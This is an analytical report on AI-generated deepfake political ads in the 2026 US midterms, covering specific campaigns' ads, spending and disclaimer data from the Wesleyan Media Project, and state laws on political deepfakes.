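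A filmmaker named Charles Curran made the video and posted it in early May. Pratt's campaign said it had not commissioned the video, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*, but Pratt shared it on his own accounts. He shared others too, including one in which he and Bass fight with lightsabers. The city depends on the film industry, and Nithya Raman, a city councillor who was also running, accused him of "amplifying the very technology replacing the workers he claims to care about". When Bass complained that some of the imagery promoted violence, Pratt called her complaint "the funniest thing I've ever heard".

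Whether such a video counts as a campaign ad depends on whether the test is who made it, who paid for it, or who published it. Curran's video was not a campaign ad if the test is who made it. Nobody outside the production can tell who paid for it because, as CBS News noted, Curran had not disclosed who financed it. An undisclosed backer would make it an outside group's ad, whether or not Pratt ever saw it. If the test is who published it, the video became Pratt's ad when he shared it with his followers. Curran's original post, if nobody paid him, was a citizen's political satire.

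Publication seems the best of these tests, mainly because outsiders can check it, but also because it puts the responsibility on someone who had a choice. Pratt suggested in a CNN interview, which the Miami Herald summarized, that he reposted a lot of supporters' material without necessarily reviewing every clip. That might excuse reposting an obscure video by mistake, but hardly the Batman video, which news outlets across the country were discussing. And if failing to review a clip were a good excuse, a campaign could show voters any deepfake it wanted by waiting for a supporter to make it and then reposting it.

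Someone scrolling past a clip of Pratt would have had trouble telling whether it came from a fan or a contractor. His campaign used freelance "clippers" to make short social media videos of him criticizing the city's leaders, according to Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'* (2026). There is no evidence that the clippers made the AI videos.

Pratt finished third in the June primary with just over a quarter of the vote, 3.5 percentage points behind Raman, who advanced to face Bass in November, according to *Spencer Pratt concedes LA mayoral race with combative message* (2026).

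An AI-altered image showed Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, with enormous muscles. His campaign told The Detroit News that its staff hadn't made the image, and Democrats posted spoofs of it, including one of Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet in a Wonder Woman suit. The campaign then released its own AI video of a muscular Rogers entering a wrestling ring and ripping open his shirt, according to a report on Newswav.

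## General election ads, September to November 2026

Republicans often aimed AI-generated ads at other Republicans in the primaries, but by September the targets were mostly Democrats. Walker (2026) wrote in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the vast majority of the cycle's AI-generated ads came from Republican campaigns and showed their Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Super PACs paid for some of the harshest ads.

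### Ken Paxton's "King James"

Ken Paxton's Senate campaign released "King James" around 8 September, to coincide with a Republican convention in Dallas. *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus* (Giatti, 2026) reported that the campaign itself paid for the ad. In it, a deepfake of James Talarico sits hunched over a desk, writing. "In the beginning," the deepfake says, "God was nonbinary." It adds that God was not Christian and created six genders, and calls Jesus a "radical feminist", as Citizens for Sanity's fake street preacher had in June. It also describes itself as "a Christian who hates Christianity". The fake Talarico starts with a pen but ends up drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. A narrator calls him "wrong for Texas" and "wrong for America", and Paxton appears on screen to approve the message.

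Talarico never gave this speech, but several of its lines come from remarks he made in 2021.

| Line in the ad | What Talarico had said | What the campaign changed |
|---|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary", in a Texas House speech against a bill on school sports teams | Made it the opening of a new Book of Genesis |
| "Let there be six genders" | That there are "many more than two biological sexes — in fact, there are six", in a committee debate on school sports | Replaced "sexes" with "genders" and made the line a command from God |
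| "A Christian who hates Christianity" | The same words, on a podcast | Left out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings so radical |

The change from "sexes" to "genders" matters most because it turns a disputable count of biological variations into a claim about gender identity. The Texas Tribune explained in March that Talarico was asking how the bill would treat intersex children, who are born without typical sex traits, and that he listed the chromosomal variations he had in mind. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, had already made the same change when he asked, "Which of the six genders is Talarico?"

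The Bible scene also changes Talarico's meaning. In the House speech, he appealed to the authority of Genesis to argue that transgender children are made in God's image, though a listener might think he had misread the passage. The fake Talarico crosses out scripture and draws himself wearing a crown.

Outlets broadly agreed that the ad put fragments of Talarico's real remarks into an invented speech, but they disagreed over whether the real fragments excused the invention. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) praised Paxton for using Talarico's "own words" but also described the monologue as fictional. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* acknowledged that the script contained fragments of real remarks. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* for FactCheck.org, also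 found real statements, some without their context. The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it hadn't used authentic footage, and the campaign did not respond.

A notice appears at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds into the ad: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." Dale Leal thought this removed any doubt. The notice does establish that the campaign used AI, but it appears after the fake Talarico has recited his version of Genesis. It also mentions only "video content", so a viewer could conclude that the campaign had added AI-generated video to a real audio recording, when it had written the speech as well.

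### How Talarico responded

Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his billionaire backers were using deepfakes to "literally put words in James' mouth". Talarico said in an NBC interview that as a legislator he had tried to ban political deepfakes because they are misleading. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," he said, according to Rogelberg.

He responded differently when an interviewer on ABC News Live asked about the original remark. He accused Paxton of "clipping my past cringey comments" to distract from a "career of corruption", Good Morning America reported. He said the comments were "meant to be deliberately provocative" and that "you can't use human categories to define God".

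Each answer is a fair response to part of the ad, since Paxton's campaign clipped some remarks and made up others. But together they may have left voters unsure whether Talarico was denying the words or regretting them. Neither answer mentions his best factual complaint, that he had said "sexes" rather than "genders".

Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk. She told Axios, for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, that he would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves", because voters in both parties distrust AI. She offered no evidence about this ad, though the deepfake did give Talarico something to talk about other than his own words.

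Paxton's campaign probably spent little on showing "King James". The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads in the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September, and that outside groups spent 82.5% of that. Paxton spent almost nothing, apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with the Republican Party. Some of that money may have gone to the ad, but it also ran for free on his X account, and news organizations repeated its lines without charge.

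The Advocate describes an AI-generated ad called "Daisy", from another conservative organization, that falsely shows Talarico as a doctor performing gender transition surgery on children. Talarico said in June that he opposes such surgery for minors.

### Dan Patrick's football ad

Over the Labor Day weekend, just before "King James" came out, Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, posted an ad on social media with deepfakes of three Democrats. At a University of Texas football game, a fake Vikki Goodwin, his opponent, proposes a "nostalgia surcharge" and taxes on soda, brisket and happiness. When the crowd chants "Texas", she says, "They should be chanting taxes instead!" A fake Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, tells Texas Tech fans that they need a permit for their finger guns. A fake Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the "12th Man",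 the university's name for its fans, has to be so gendered.

A viewer who laughs at the happiness tax and the rest of the list could still believe that Goodwin wants a soda tax, because some American cities have one. Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that ads like this make it hard for viewers to separate fact from fiction. Her Democratic colleagues also complained to the University of Texas that Patrick had used its brand without written consent. The B-52s had raised a similar objection to Cornyn's "Love Shack" video. Both complaints were about the use of someone else's property, which is easier to prove than deception.

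### The "Death to America" card in Michigan

The super PAC Front Line Action sponsored the ad with the board game, which attacks Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan. The campaign of his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had used AI to make Rogers look like a superhero and a wrestler, but Rogers did not sponsor this ad.

One scene is a fabricated family photograph of El-Sayed with Hasan Piker, a left-wing podcaster, and four women wearing niqabs (face veils). In another, El-Sayed, Piker and El-Sayed's half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi, play a game that resembles Risk. The cards read "Death to America", "Do not Celebrate Thanksgiving" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026).

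The ad carries written and spoken disclaimers saying that the sponsor created it "in whole or in part" with AI. Few AI-generated ads disclosed this much. Viewers could tell without a disclaimer that a board game with a "Celebrate 9/11" card is not a real product. The harmful suggestion is that El-Sayed holds these views or enjoys the company of people who do, and the disclaimers don't address it.

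Front Line Action told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and "individuals associated with or supportive of his campaign". This defence is weaker for any card based on a supporter's statement, because the ad shows El-Sayed playing the game even though he may never have said or thought anything like what is on the card. The group could have put a source beside each card to let viewers tell his statements from other people's. Solender does not report a reply from El-Sayed.

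The ad may have been cheap. A federal filing dated 14 September lists $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for production, both to oppose El-Sayed, with a first distribution date of 12 September, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The filing does not name an ad. If it refers to this one, production made up about 13% of the cost, although the group could have bought more airtime later.

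### Bruce Blakeman, Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani in New York

Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive and Republican candidate for governor of New York, used AI throughout his campaign. He was running against the Democratic incumbent, Kathy Hochul, but many of his videos also featured Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, who was not on the ballot.

On 1 September Blakeman posted a 43-second imitation of a prescription drug commercial. AI-generated versions of Hochul and Mamdani introduce themselves in a sunny park, work in a garden and ride bicycles while talking about making the state unaffordable. A voiceover calls Hochul "the political delusion pill" and mentions what four more years could cost New Yorkers. Blakeman's accompanying post, quoted in 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, listed what he called the real side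 effects, including 48 utility rate hikes and higher taxes.

Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, pointed out that small text reading "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stays on the screen for the whole video, but nothing mentions AI. The campaign evidently had room for an AI notice. Blakeman defended his AI videos as satire, telling a local television station, "People find it humorous." The drug commercial is a familiar enough format for most viewers to get the joke in the end, though Goldin wrote that the video looks at first like a typical campaign ad.

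Hochul's campaign replied that Blakeman had "resorted to straight up lying" and that it "doesn't need AI ads" to criticize his record on property taxes and crime. The state Democratic Party had complained to the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's use of AI.

The September video was part of a series. In May, Blakeman had posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park*, with cloned voices of Mamdani and Hochul. Mamdani's voice says that higher utility costs are good because "they encourage behavior change", and Hochul's voice talks of "temporary hardship". The campaign denied breaking election law but added an AI disclaimer after a reporter from City & State (2026) asked about it. Other videos and images showed the pair as thieves, professional movers and basketball players, according to Newsday. In response to questions from Gothamist, the campaign credited a volunteer and its growing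 "digital army". Gothamist also noticed a small "AI" in the corner of one video. The campaign had labeled earlier material, so it almost certainly knew about the issue by September.

Some of Blakeman's AI-generated ads left out Mamdani. In one, three invented characters (a drug dealer, an undocumented immigrant and an energy executive) declare their support for Hochul. Cuomo had used the same device in "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani". In another Blakeman ad, released by mid-October, the Tooth Fairy can't find enough cash for the children and says she "just can't afford to be the Tooth Fairy in Kathy Hochul's New York". This ad is hard to object to as a deepfake because it makes a point about the cost of living without inventing statements by a real person.

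An earlier Blakeman ad began, "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like." It then showed a fake Hochul attending an expensive dinner and standing outside a police precinct, where a man offered her crack. The opening line discloses the use of AI, but it also implies that a neutral machine came up with the criticism, when the campaign decided what to ask for and which results to keep.

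### Jon Ossoff's beauty treatments in Georgia

In November 2025, Mike Collins's campaign used a deepfake that showed Jon Ossoff sneering at farmers. During the general election, Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, attacked Ossoff with a series of ads in which a fake version of him receives beauty treatments while a narrator says that he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up". The ads had no AI disclaimer, and Georgia did not require one.

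The jokes refer to his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup, so these ads have a firmer factual basis than the Collins video, whose entire speech was invented. But a super PAC could have shown the amount on screen and let viewers judge whether it was unusual for someone who often appears on television. The AI footage gives viewers an impression of vanity instead of the amount. It also looks like something a camera could have recorded, unlike Blakeman's Tooth Fairy.

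Ossoff told C-SPAN that deepfakes in political advertising were "deeply troubling" and a "slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate". He wanted the ad to "come down immediately". Solender was still describing a series of ads in mid-October, so Ossoff's demand does not seem to have discouraged the sponsor.

### Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Kansas

In mid-October, Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, released an ad in which a fake Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, talks about taxes, abortion and data centers. "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers," the fake Shapiro says. He adds that he fast-tracked data centers in the state right after "they handed me $5 million in political contributions".

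The disclaimer is unusual because the deepfake itself delivers it, which makes it hard to miss. But the fake Shapiro then immediately confesses to something close to bribery. The real Shapiro made no such confession, and the true statement about AI may make the accusation that follows sound more honest. It is also odd that Garrity used AI to attack an opponent over data centers, which AI depends on. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their area. Shapiro's spokesman, Manuel Bonder, called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

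In Kentucky's 6th Congressional District, No Going Back PAC, backed by the Trump-aligned super PAC MAGA Inc., used AI in several ads to help the Republican candidate, Ralph Alvarado. One ad contains several deepfakes of the Democratic candidate, Zach Dembo, including a shot of him staring into the camera. "I expected them to lie about my record," Dembo told Axios, "but I did not expect them to lie about my appearance." Fact-checkers rarely deal with this kind of fakery, and a stare isn't a claim that anyone can prove false. With AI, a sponsor can generate any expression instead of searching for an unflattering photograph.

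Senate Leadership Fund also used AI in the Kansas race between Republican senator Roger Marshall and Democrat Adam Hamilton. Hamilton's campaign said that Marshall and a super PAC supporting him, Main Street Fund, had used AI-generated images of Hamilton too. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that Marshall's campaign did not respond to a request for comment. Hamilton's campaign is therefore the only source for the accusation, and the dispute over Bridget Brink's picture in Michigan showed that such accusations can be hard to confirm.

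AI-generated ads also appeared in races with lesser-known candidates. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found ten ads in Kansas, including some in the race for attorney general, with total spending of about $7 million. It had also found three in Missouri, with total spending of about $1.5 million, including at least one in a state House race.

### Placing opponents in bad company

Blakeman's gardening scene and Front Line Action's board game both show the ad's target with someone the intended audience already dislikes. This technique does not require the target to say or do anything objectionable.

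The technique was common in the primaries. Paxton had shown Cornyn with Jasmine Crockett, a super PAC had shown Thomas Massie in a hotel with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and another ad had shown a friendly Barack Obama with Bobby Charles in Maine. All three ads portrayed a Republican to Republican voters as secretly close to Democrats. That accusation doesn't work against a Democrat, so in the general election sponsors paired Democrats with people whom moderate voters might consider too far left. They paired Hochul with Mamdani and El-Sayed with Piker.

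Long before AI, campaigns printed photographs of two people side by side. Readers understood that a designer had paired them and that the two might never have met. A video of two politicians riding bicycles together shows them as friends. In Hochul's case, viewers have little reason to doubt the friendship, because a governor and the mayor of her state's largest city meet as part of their jobs.

Sponsors usually begin with a real connection, such as Cornyn's "dance partner" remark about Crockett. When Paxton posted his ad, he wrote that Cornyn had been "dancing late into the night with liberal lunatics like Jasmine Crockett", The Texas Tribune reported. Front Line Action likewise pointed to people associated with El-Sayed's campaign. A fact-checker can confirm that two people worked on a bill or appeared at an event together, but it is much harder to check how close they are, which is mostly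 what the AI-generated scene exaggerates.

Abdelhadi, the second person in the scene, also has a reasonable complaint. Crockett joked about the free airtime, but she was a candidate at the time. Abdelhadi was not running against Rogers, and an ad that shows her playing a game with a "Celebrate 9/11" card harms her reputation whether or not her half-brother loses votes because of it.

### Democratic ads and candidates' pledges

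Democrats sponsored 12% of the AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October, but few from the autumn attracted much attention. Hamilton's campaign told Higginbotham that it had used an AI voice-over in one ad on Meta's platforms and no AI in its television ads. A synthetic narrator that imitates nobody is very different from a fake opponent. Outsiders would also probably miss it if a campaign did not admit to it, so Democrats could have run more AI-generated ads than the project found.

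Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributed the difference between the parties to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology. Trump and other Republican leaders had openly supported AI, so Republican candidates had less reason to fear that their own voters would object. This is consistent with the fear of backlash that consultants had described in 2024. The difference between the parties may not last, since the Gallup poll found that 63% of Republicans also opposed local data centers, though people who oppose data centers may still accept AI-generated ads.

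Ossoff had made the clearest pledge, after the Collins video in November 2025. It covered fabricated actions as well as words, so a similar promise from Senate Leadership Fund might have ruled out depicting the beauty treatments. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution had asked candidates' campaigns to make the pledge, and even a candidate who signed it could not have bound a super PAC.

Other Democrats said less than Ossoff had. Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that there was no "need for me to put out negative AI ads", because plenty of information about Patrick was already available. Hochul's campaign made the same point about Blakeman. Neither promised not to run such ads if circumstances changed. Hamilton supported a federal law that would allow AI-generated ads as long as campaigns labelled them. Hochul had gone further in January, saying she would seek to ban AI-generated depictions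 of candidates in ads during the 90 days before an election.

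## How many ads ran, who paid and how many were labelled

Reporters noticed most of the ads described so far, and NBC News found its 15 in March the same way. The Wesleyan Media Project searched more widely, and its list grew from 33 ads in late May to 220 by 11 October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the 220 had run in 34 states.

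### How the project found the ads

The project identified ads containing AI through news reports, AI disclaimers, its own coders and AdImpact's reports. Because the coders had only just started in May, most of the first 33 ads probably came from disclaimers and published reports. All of these methods can miss subtle uses of AI, so the project calls its totals an undercount.

The project could also have counted some ads made without AI. A coder might mistake an odd-looking shot for AI, and without the original footage or an admission from the sponsor, the team has to judge by eye. The dispute over Bridget Brink's picture in Michigan showed how uncertain such judgments can be. But the project would have to have wrongly counted a lot of ads to outnumber the ones it missed, so "at least" still seems fair.

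| Date published | Ads | Spending | Average per ad | Republican share | Democratic share | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaigns, for comparison | Not given | Under $50,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 48% of ads |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | $488,000 | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 31% of ads, 22% of spending |
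| 15 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | $623,000 | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 27% of ads |
| 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million | – | 90% (see below) | – | – |

The September row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The $137 million total, based on data through 11 October, comes from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

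The $187 million figure comes from an article by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute, which Deck summarized nine days after the election. Deck does not name the source of the data, but it is probably Wesleyan, because he says the total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and $187 million is about 3,700 times Wesleyan's $50,000.

That multiple means little because the 2024 figure is close to zero. If the project had missed one 2024 ad with a typical 2026 budget, the multiple would fall below 300. It may well have missed some. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project called its AI count "a new line of analysis", which suggests that it had searched the 2024 ads less closely. Even so, it is hard to believe that more than $100 million of AI-generated ads went unnoticed in 2024.

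### Average spending per ad

The average fell over the summer and then rose. The fall probably had more to do with how coders found the ads than with sponsors' budgets. Ads that make the news tend to be in big races, and coders would have added ads from smaller races as they caught up. One expensive ad could also have raised the May average. Wesleyan's totals for the cycle include the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, so if the AI list goes back that far, Josh Gottheimer's boxing ad would account for millions of the first $19.7 million.

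Between September and October, the list grew by 56 ads and $57 million in spending. Some of that money went to ads that were already on the list and still running, so the average of about $1 million per new ad may overstate what the new ads cost.

Spending per ad also varied widely around the average of about $600,000. The ten ads found in Kansas averaged about $700,000, while the federal filing that may refer to Front Line Action's board game ad lists only $80,000 for media.

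### The AI share of all ad spending

Wesleyan also publishes totals for all political ads, but not always for the same dates as its AI counts.

| AI-generated ads | All ads | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| $19.7 million (late May) | Just under $2 billion (late May) | 1.0% |
| Just under $80 million (4 September) | Just under $3 billion (9 August) | 2.7% |
| $137 million (11 October) | Over $7 billion (late October) | 2.0% |
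| $187 million (after the election) | Over $7 billion (late October) | 2.7% |

The August total comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, and the $7 billion comes from its *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The September share is too high because the AI figure includes almost four more weeks of ads than the total it is divided by. The 2.0% is too low for the opposite reason, and the last 2.7% is again too high. The share that researchers could trace over the whole cycle was therefore probably between 2% and 2.7%.

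The May and August totals cover only races for Congress and governor, while the AI list includes at least one state House race. The $7 billion may cover more kinds of race than the earlier totals. Because of these differences, the table can't show whether the AI share rose after the summer. Spending on AI-generated ads more than doubled between early September and the election, but so did total ad spending.

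Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, wrote that nearly a quarter of midterm ad spending had gone to AI-generated ads. That can't be right, because a quarter of even the $3 billion spent by early August would be $750 million, more than five times the $137 million Wesleyan had found by October. The $137 million is not much more than the $100 million that sponsors spent on the Ohio Senate race in two weeks.

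### Republican and Democratic spending

Republican candidates and groups accounted for about 23 of the 33 ads in May, 131 of the 164 in September and 178 of the 220 in October. Their share of the money grew faster than their share of the ads. By October they had spent about $120 million, the figure in the headline of Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Their spending had risen by about $54 million since September, which was about 95% of all new spending on the ads.

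Deck gives the final Republican share as 90% of the ads, but that figure is more likely the share of spending. Republicans had 81% of the ads on 11 October, so the project would have had to add about 200 more, all Republican, to reach 90%. Their share of spending was already 88%, and would have reached 90% if they accounted for about 95% of the last $50 million, as they had of the money added between September and October.

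Part of the difference between the number of ads and the amount spent may come from who bought the airtime. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said in October that Republicans relied more on outside groups and were therefore "paying more per ad". In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, spending for Republicans was 36% higher than for Democrats, but Republicans had only 20% more broadcast spots. Their share of spending on AI-generated ads may therefore be higher than their share of the AI-generated ads that viewers saw.

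Wesleyan's published totals for AI-generated ads group sponsors by party but not by type, so it is unclear how much of this advertising came from super PACs and how much from candidates. In early October, outside groups paid for 77% of all advertising in the Texas Senate race and 82% in Ohio's. If AI-generated ads followed the same pattern, super PACs and similar groups paid for most of them in the big Senate races.

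### Why Republicans used AI more

Republicans accounted for 88% of spending on AI-generated ads over the whole cycle, compared with 58% of Senate ad spending in the two weeks to 11 October. Their higher ad spending in general explains little of their lead in AI ads.

The project found almost seven times as many AI-generated ads sponsored by Republicans as by Democrats. Undetected Democratic ads can't easily explain this gap, because the project would have had to miss about 150 more Democratic ads than Republican ones for the parties to be equal. Republican consultants were also more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day, but that difference was much smaller than the gap in ads.

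Another explanation is the White House's example, which Mike Collins cited when he defended his deepfake of Ossoff. Collins's is only one campaign, and Democrats saw the same White House videos, but the example could have mattered more to Republicans because they risk less criticism from allies when they imitate a Republican president. Nobody seems to have asked a large number of sponsors whether the example influenced them.

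Ridout explained it slightly differently, telling Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new techniques slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. He thought Republicans had less to fear. Tech Times UK describes Democrats as betting instead that voters' concern about fabricated content could make the technology a liability.

The polls support this only weakly. Republicans are a little less sceptical of AI than Americans in general, but in a poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, more of them still thought it mostly bad (27%) than mostly good (22%). They also can't be very tolerant of deepfakes. In an October survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Greenwood, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even if the other 5% were all Republicans, only one Republican in eight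 would accept such a video, assuming Republicans are two-fifths of likely voters.

Ridout could still be right about why campaigns acted as they did. Consultants may have believed that Republican voters would not mind, or that voters who disapprove in a survey would not change their vote over it. Either belief, even if false, would be enough to produce the difference.

Low cost is the least convincing explanation for the difference between the parties, because Democrats can buy the same tools at the same price. It does help explain why there were so many more ads than in 2024. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) describes the ads as cheaper, and the Republican strategist Brady Smith said that AI is inexpensive enough for down-ballot candidates and local groups, The Express Tribune reported.

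AI's low cost might favour Republicans when their candidate's own campaign is heavily outspent. Over two weeks in early October, Ken Paxton's campaign spent $0.7 million on ads, against $16.6 million by James Talarico's, and left most of the spending to outside groups. A campaign in that position benefits from a cheap video that people will share for free. This could explain "King James", but not why well-funded super PACs used AI.

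Production is a small part of what those groups spend on an ad. According to Political Bytes (2026), the marketing company Media Culture estimates that a traditional ad costs around $1,000 or more to produce. Filming a honky-tonk full of dancers and two politicians' doubles would cost more than $1,000, but even $50,000 would be less than a tenth of the average spending on an AI-generated ad. Large sponsors gain more from speed and from scenes they could not have filmed than from lower production costs.

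The content of those scenes may be a better explanation. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that AI let Republicans put opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Erika Franklin Fowler, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, noted that Republican candidates were advertising their connections to Trump unusually often for a midterm when the president was unpopular. Democrats who wanted to show an opponent next to Trump could therefore often use the opponent's own footage instead of faking it. This explanation is a guess, and it would not account for ads such as the one in which Jon Ossoff receives beauty treatments.

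### Whether labelling really fell

The share of ads on the list with an AI disclaimer fell from 48% in May to 31% in September and 27% in October. The number of labelled ads rose from 16 to about 51 and then about 59, but the number of unlabelled ads grew much faster, from 17 in May to about 161 in October.

Much of the drop in the labelled share between May and September probably came from how the project searched. Searching for disclaimers helps find only labelled ads. Suppose that sponsors had labelled 31% of their ads all along and that the project had found every labelled one by May. Its 16 labelled ads would then imply a true total of about 52, so missing 19 unlabelled ads would have been enough to produce the 48% share. The project could easily have missed that many, because its coders had barely started. The May sample was also so small that three more or fewer labels would have changed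 the share by nine percentage points.

The later drop is harder to explain this way, because the coders were already contributing by September. Only about 15% of the 56 ads that the project added between September and October had a disclaimer, compared with about 27% of those it added over the summer. The coders may still have been working through older ads, but sponsors may also have run more ads in places such as Georgia and Kansas that did not require a label. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed the missing disclosures on the patchwork of state laws. So there may have been a modest real decline in the autumn. Comparing ads by the date they first ran, rather than the date the project found them, would help to show whether there was.

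The ad totals are minimums because the project can miss ads. It is most likely to miss unlabelled ones, so the true labelled share was probably below 27% throughout.

Labelled ads also tended to have less money behind them. In September, they made up 31% of the list but 22% of the spending. They averaged about $345,000 each, compared with about $550,000 for the rest.

### Kinds of label

In calculating its rate, Wesleyan counts an ad as labelled whether the disclaimer is a faint watermark or a sentence read aloud. Some labels were much easier to miss than others.

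| Label | Examples | Who could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Small or faint text in a corner | The NRSC's deepfakes of Chuck Schumer and James Talarico | Anyone scrolling quickly or watching on a phone |
| Notice at the start | MAGA KY's "throuple" ad about Thomas Massie | People who see only a later clip |
| Notice partway through | Ken Paxton's "King James", after 20 seconds | People who stop watching before it appears |
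| Notice at the end | Paxton's dance ad; the dating app ad by Texans for a Conservative Majority | People who don't watch to the end |
| Spoken line | Kat Wall's parody of Angelia Orr; Stacy Garrity's fake Josh Shapiro | People who watch with the sound off |
| Platform label | YouTube's notice on Jasmine Crockett's baby video | People who see a copy on another site |
| None | John Cornyn's "show dog" ad; Senate Leadership Fund's ads about Jon Ossoff; Bruce Blakeman's drug commercial | Everyone |

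The Washington Examiner reported where the notice appeared in the Massie ad. Some sponsors used more than one notice. Gottheimer put one at the start and another at the end of his boxing ad, and Front Line Action used both written and spoken disclaimers.

Sponsors don't control platform labels, so the labels are useful when a sponsor would rather not disclose AI use. But the label is lost when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. Wesleyan's figures cover disclaimers in the ads themselves, so a video with only a YouTube notice presumably counts as unlabelled.

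A label's wording matters as well as its position. Viewers who read "AI generated" learn that something is fake but not what, and "in whole or in part" is hardly more specific. Bill Spadea's 2025 ad against Jack Ciattarelli had one of the most informative labels, which said that the quotes were real and the voice was AI, but the text was faint.

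## The state laws that applied to the ads

An ad without an AI disclaimer could be legal. Georgia, Ohio and Massachusetts did not require one, and the Texas ban on political deepfakes covered only the last 30 days before an election. Disclosure laws in other states had exceptions, and it was unclear whether the laws applied to candidates for Congress.

### How many states had a law

Counts of the states with a law on political deepfakes ranged from 26 to "more than 30" during 2026, mostly because they were made at different times. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which covers bills in every state, lists five states that passed their first lasting law in the first half of the year: Vermont, Maine and Tennessee in March, Maryland in May and Louisiana in June. The group called Maryland the 30th state in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. By the same method, the total would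 have been 26 at the start of the year, 29 after the March laws and 31 after Louisiana's.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) also counted 31 in June, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). FiftyPlusOne cited NCSL for "at least 29" that month, probably because NCSL had not yet updated its page.

Ballotpedia and NCSL both gave a figure of 28 states, but they counted different things. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states with laws on 9 January, two more than Public Citizen's method gives for that date. Ballotpedia may have included Hawaii, whose law a court struck down, and New Jersey, which has criminal penalties for deepfakes in general. In NCSL's June count, 28 states required disclosure, and NCSL classed the other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, as prohibition states.

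Counts of these laws also vary because sources define them differently. The law firm Wiley's count of "more than 30" in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* included laws that let people sue over the use of their likeness, such as Virginia's. Public Citizen lists only vetoed or tabled bills for Virginia. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reached 31 by including laws that courts had blocked. It also listed Oregon as a fourth prohibition state, which seems to be a mistake, because a Montana Legislature summary describes Oregon's law as requiring a disclaimer.

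None of these totals shows how many of the laws states could enforce. In September, for example, a judge found Montana's law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

### Which ads the laws covered

Two Michigan statutes illustrate the main choices. The first, in the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, requires a label on any paid ad about a candidate, election or ballot question if AI generated any of its images, audio or video "in whole or substantially". The label is required even if the ad doesn't mislead anyone or show a real person, so a rule like this could cover an invented crowd such as the one in Jasmine Crockett's ad.

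Michigan's second statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers deepfakes of any individual. Elias Law Group's *Michigan Introduces Disclaimer Requirements on Political Ads Using AI* notes that it also applies to unpaid posts. The Maine and Tennessee laws cover only deepfakes of candidates, so a deepfake of someone who isn't running, such as an opponent's relative, would need no label there.

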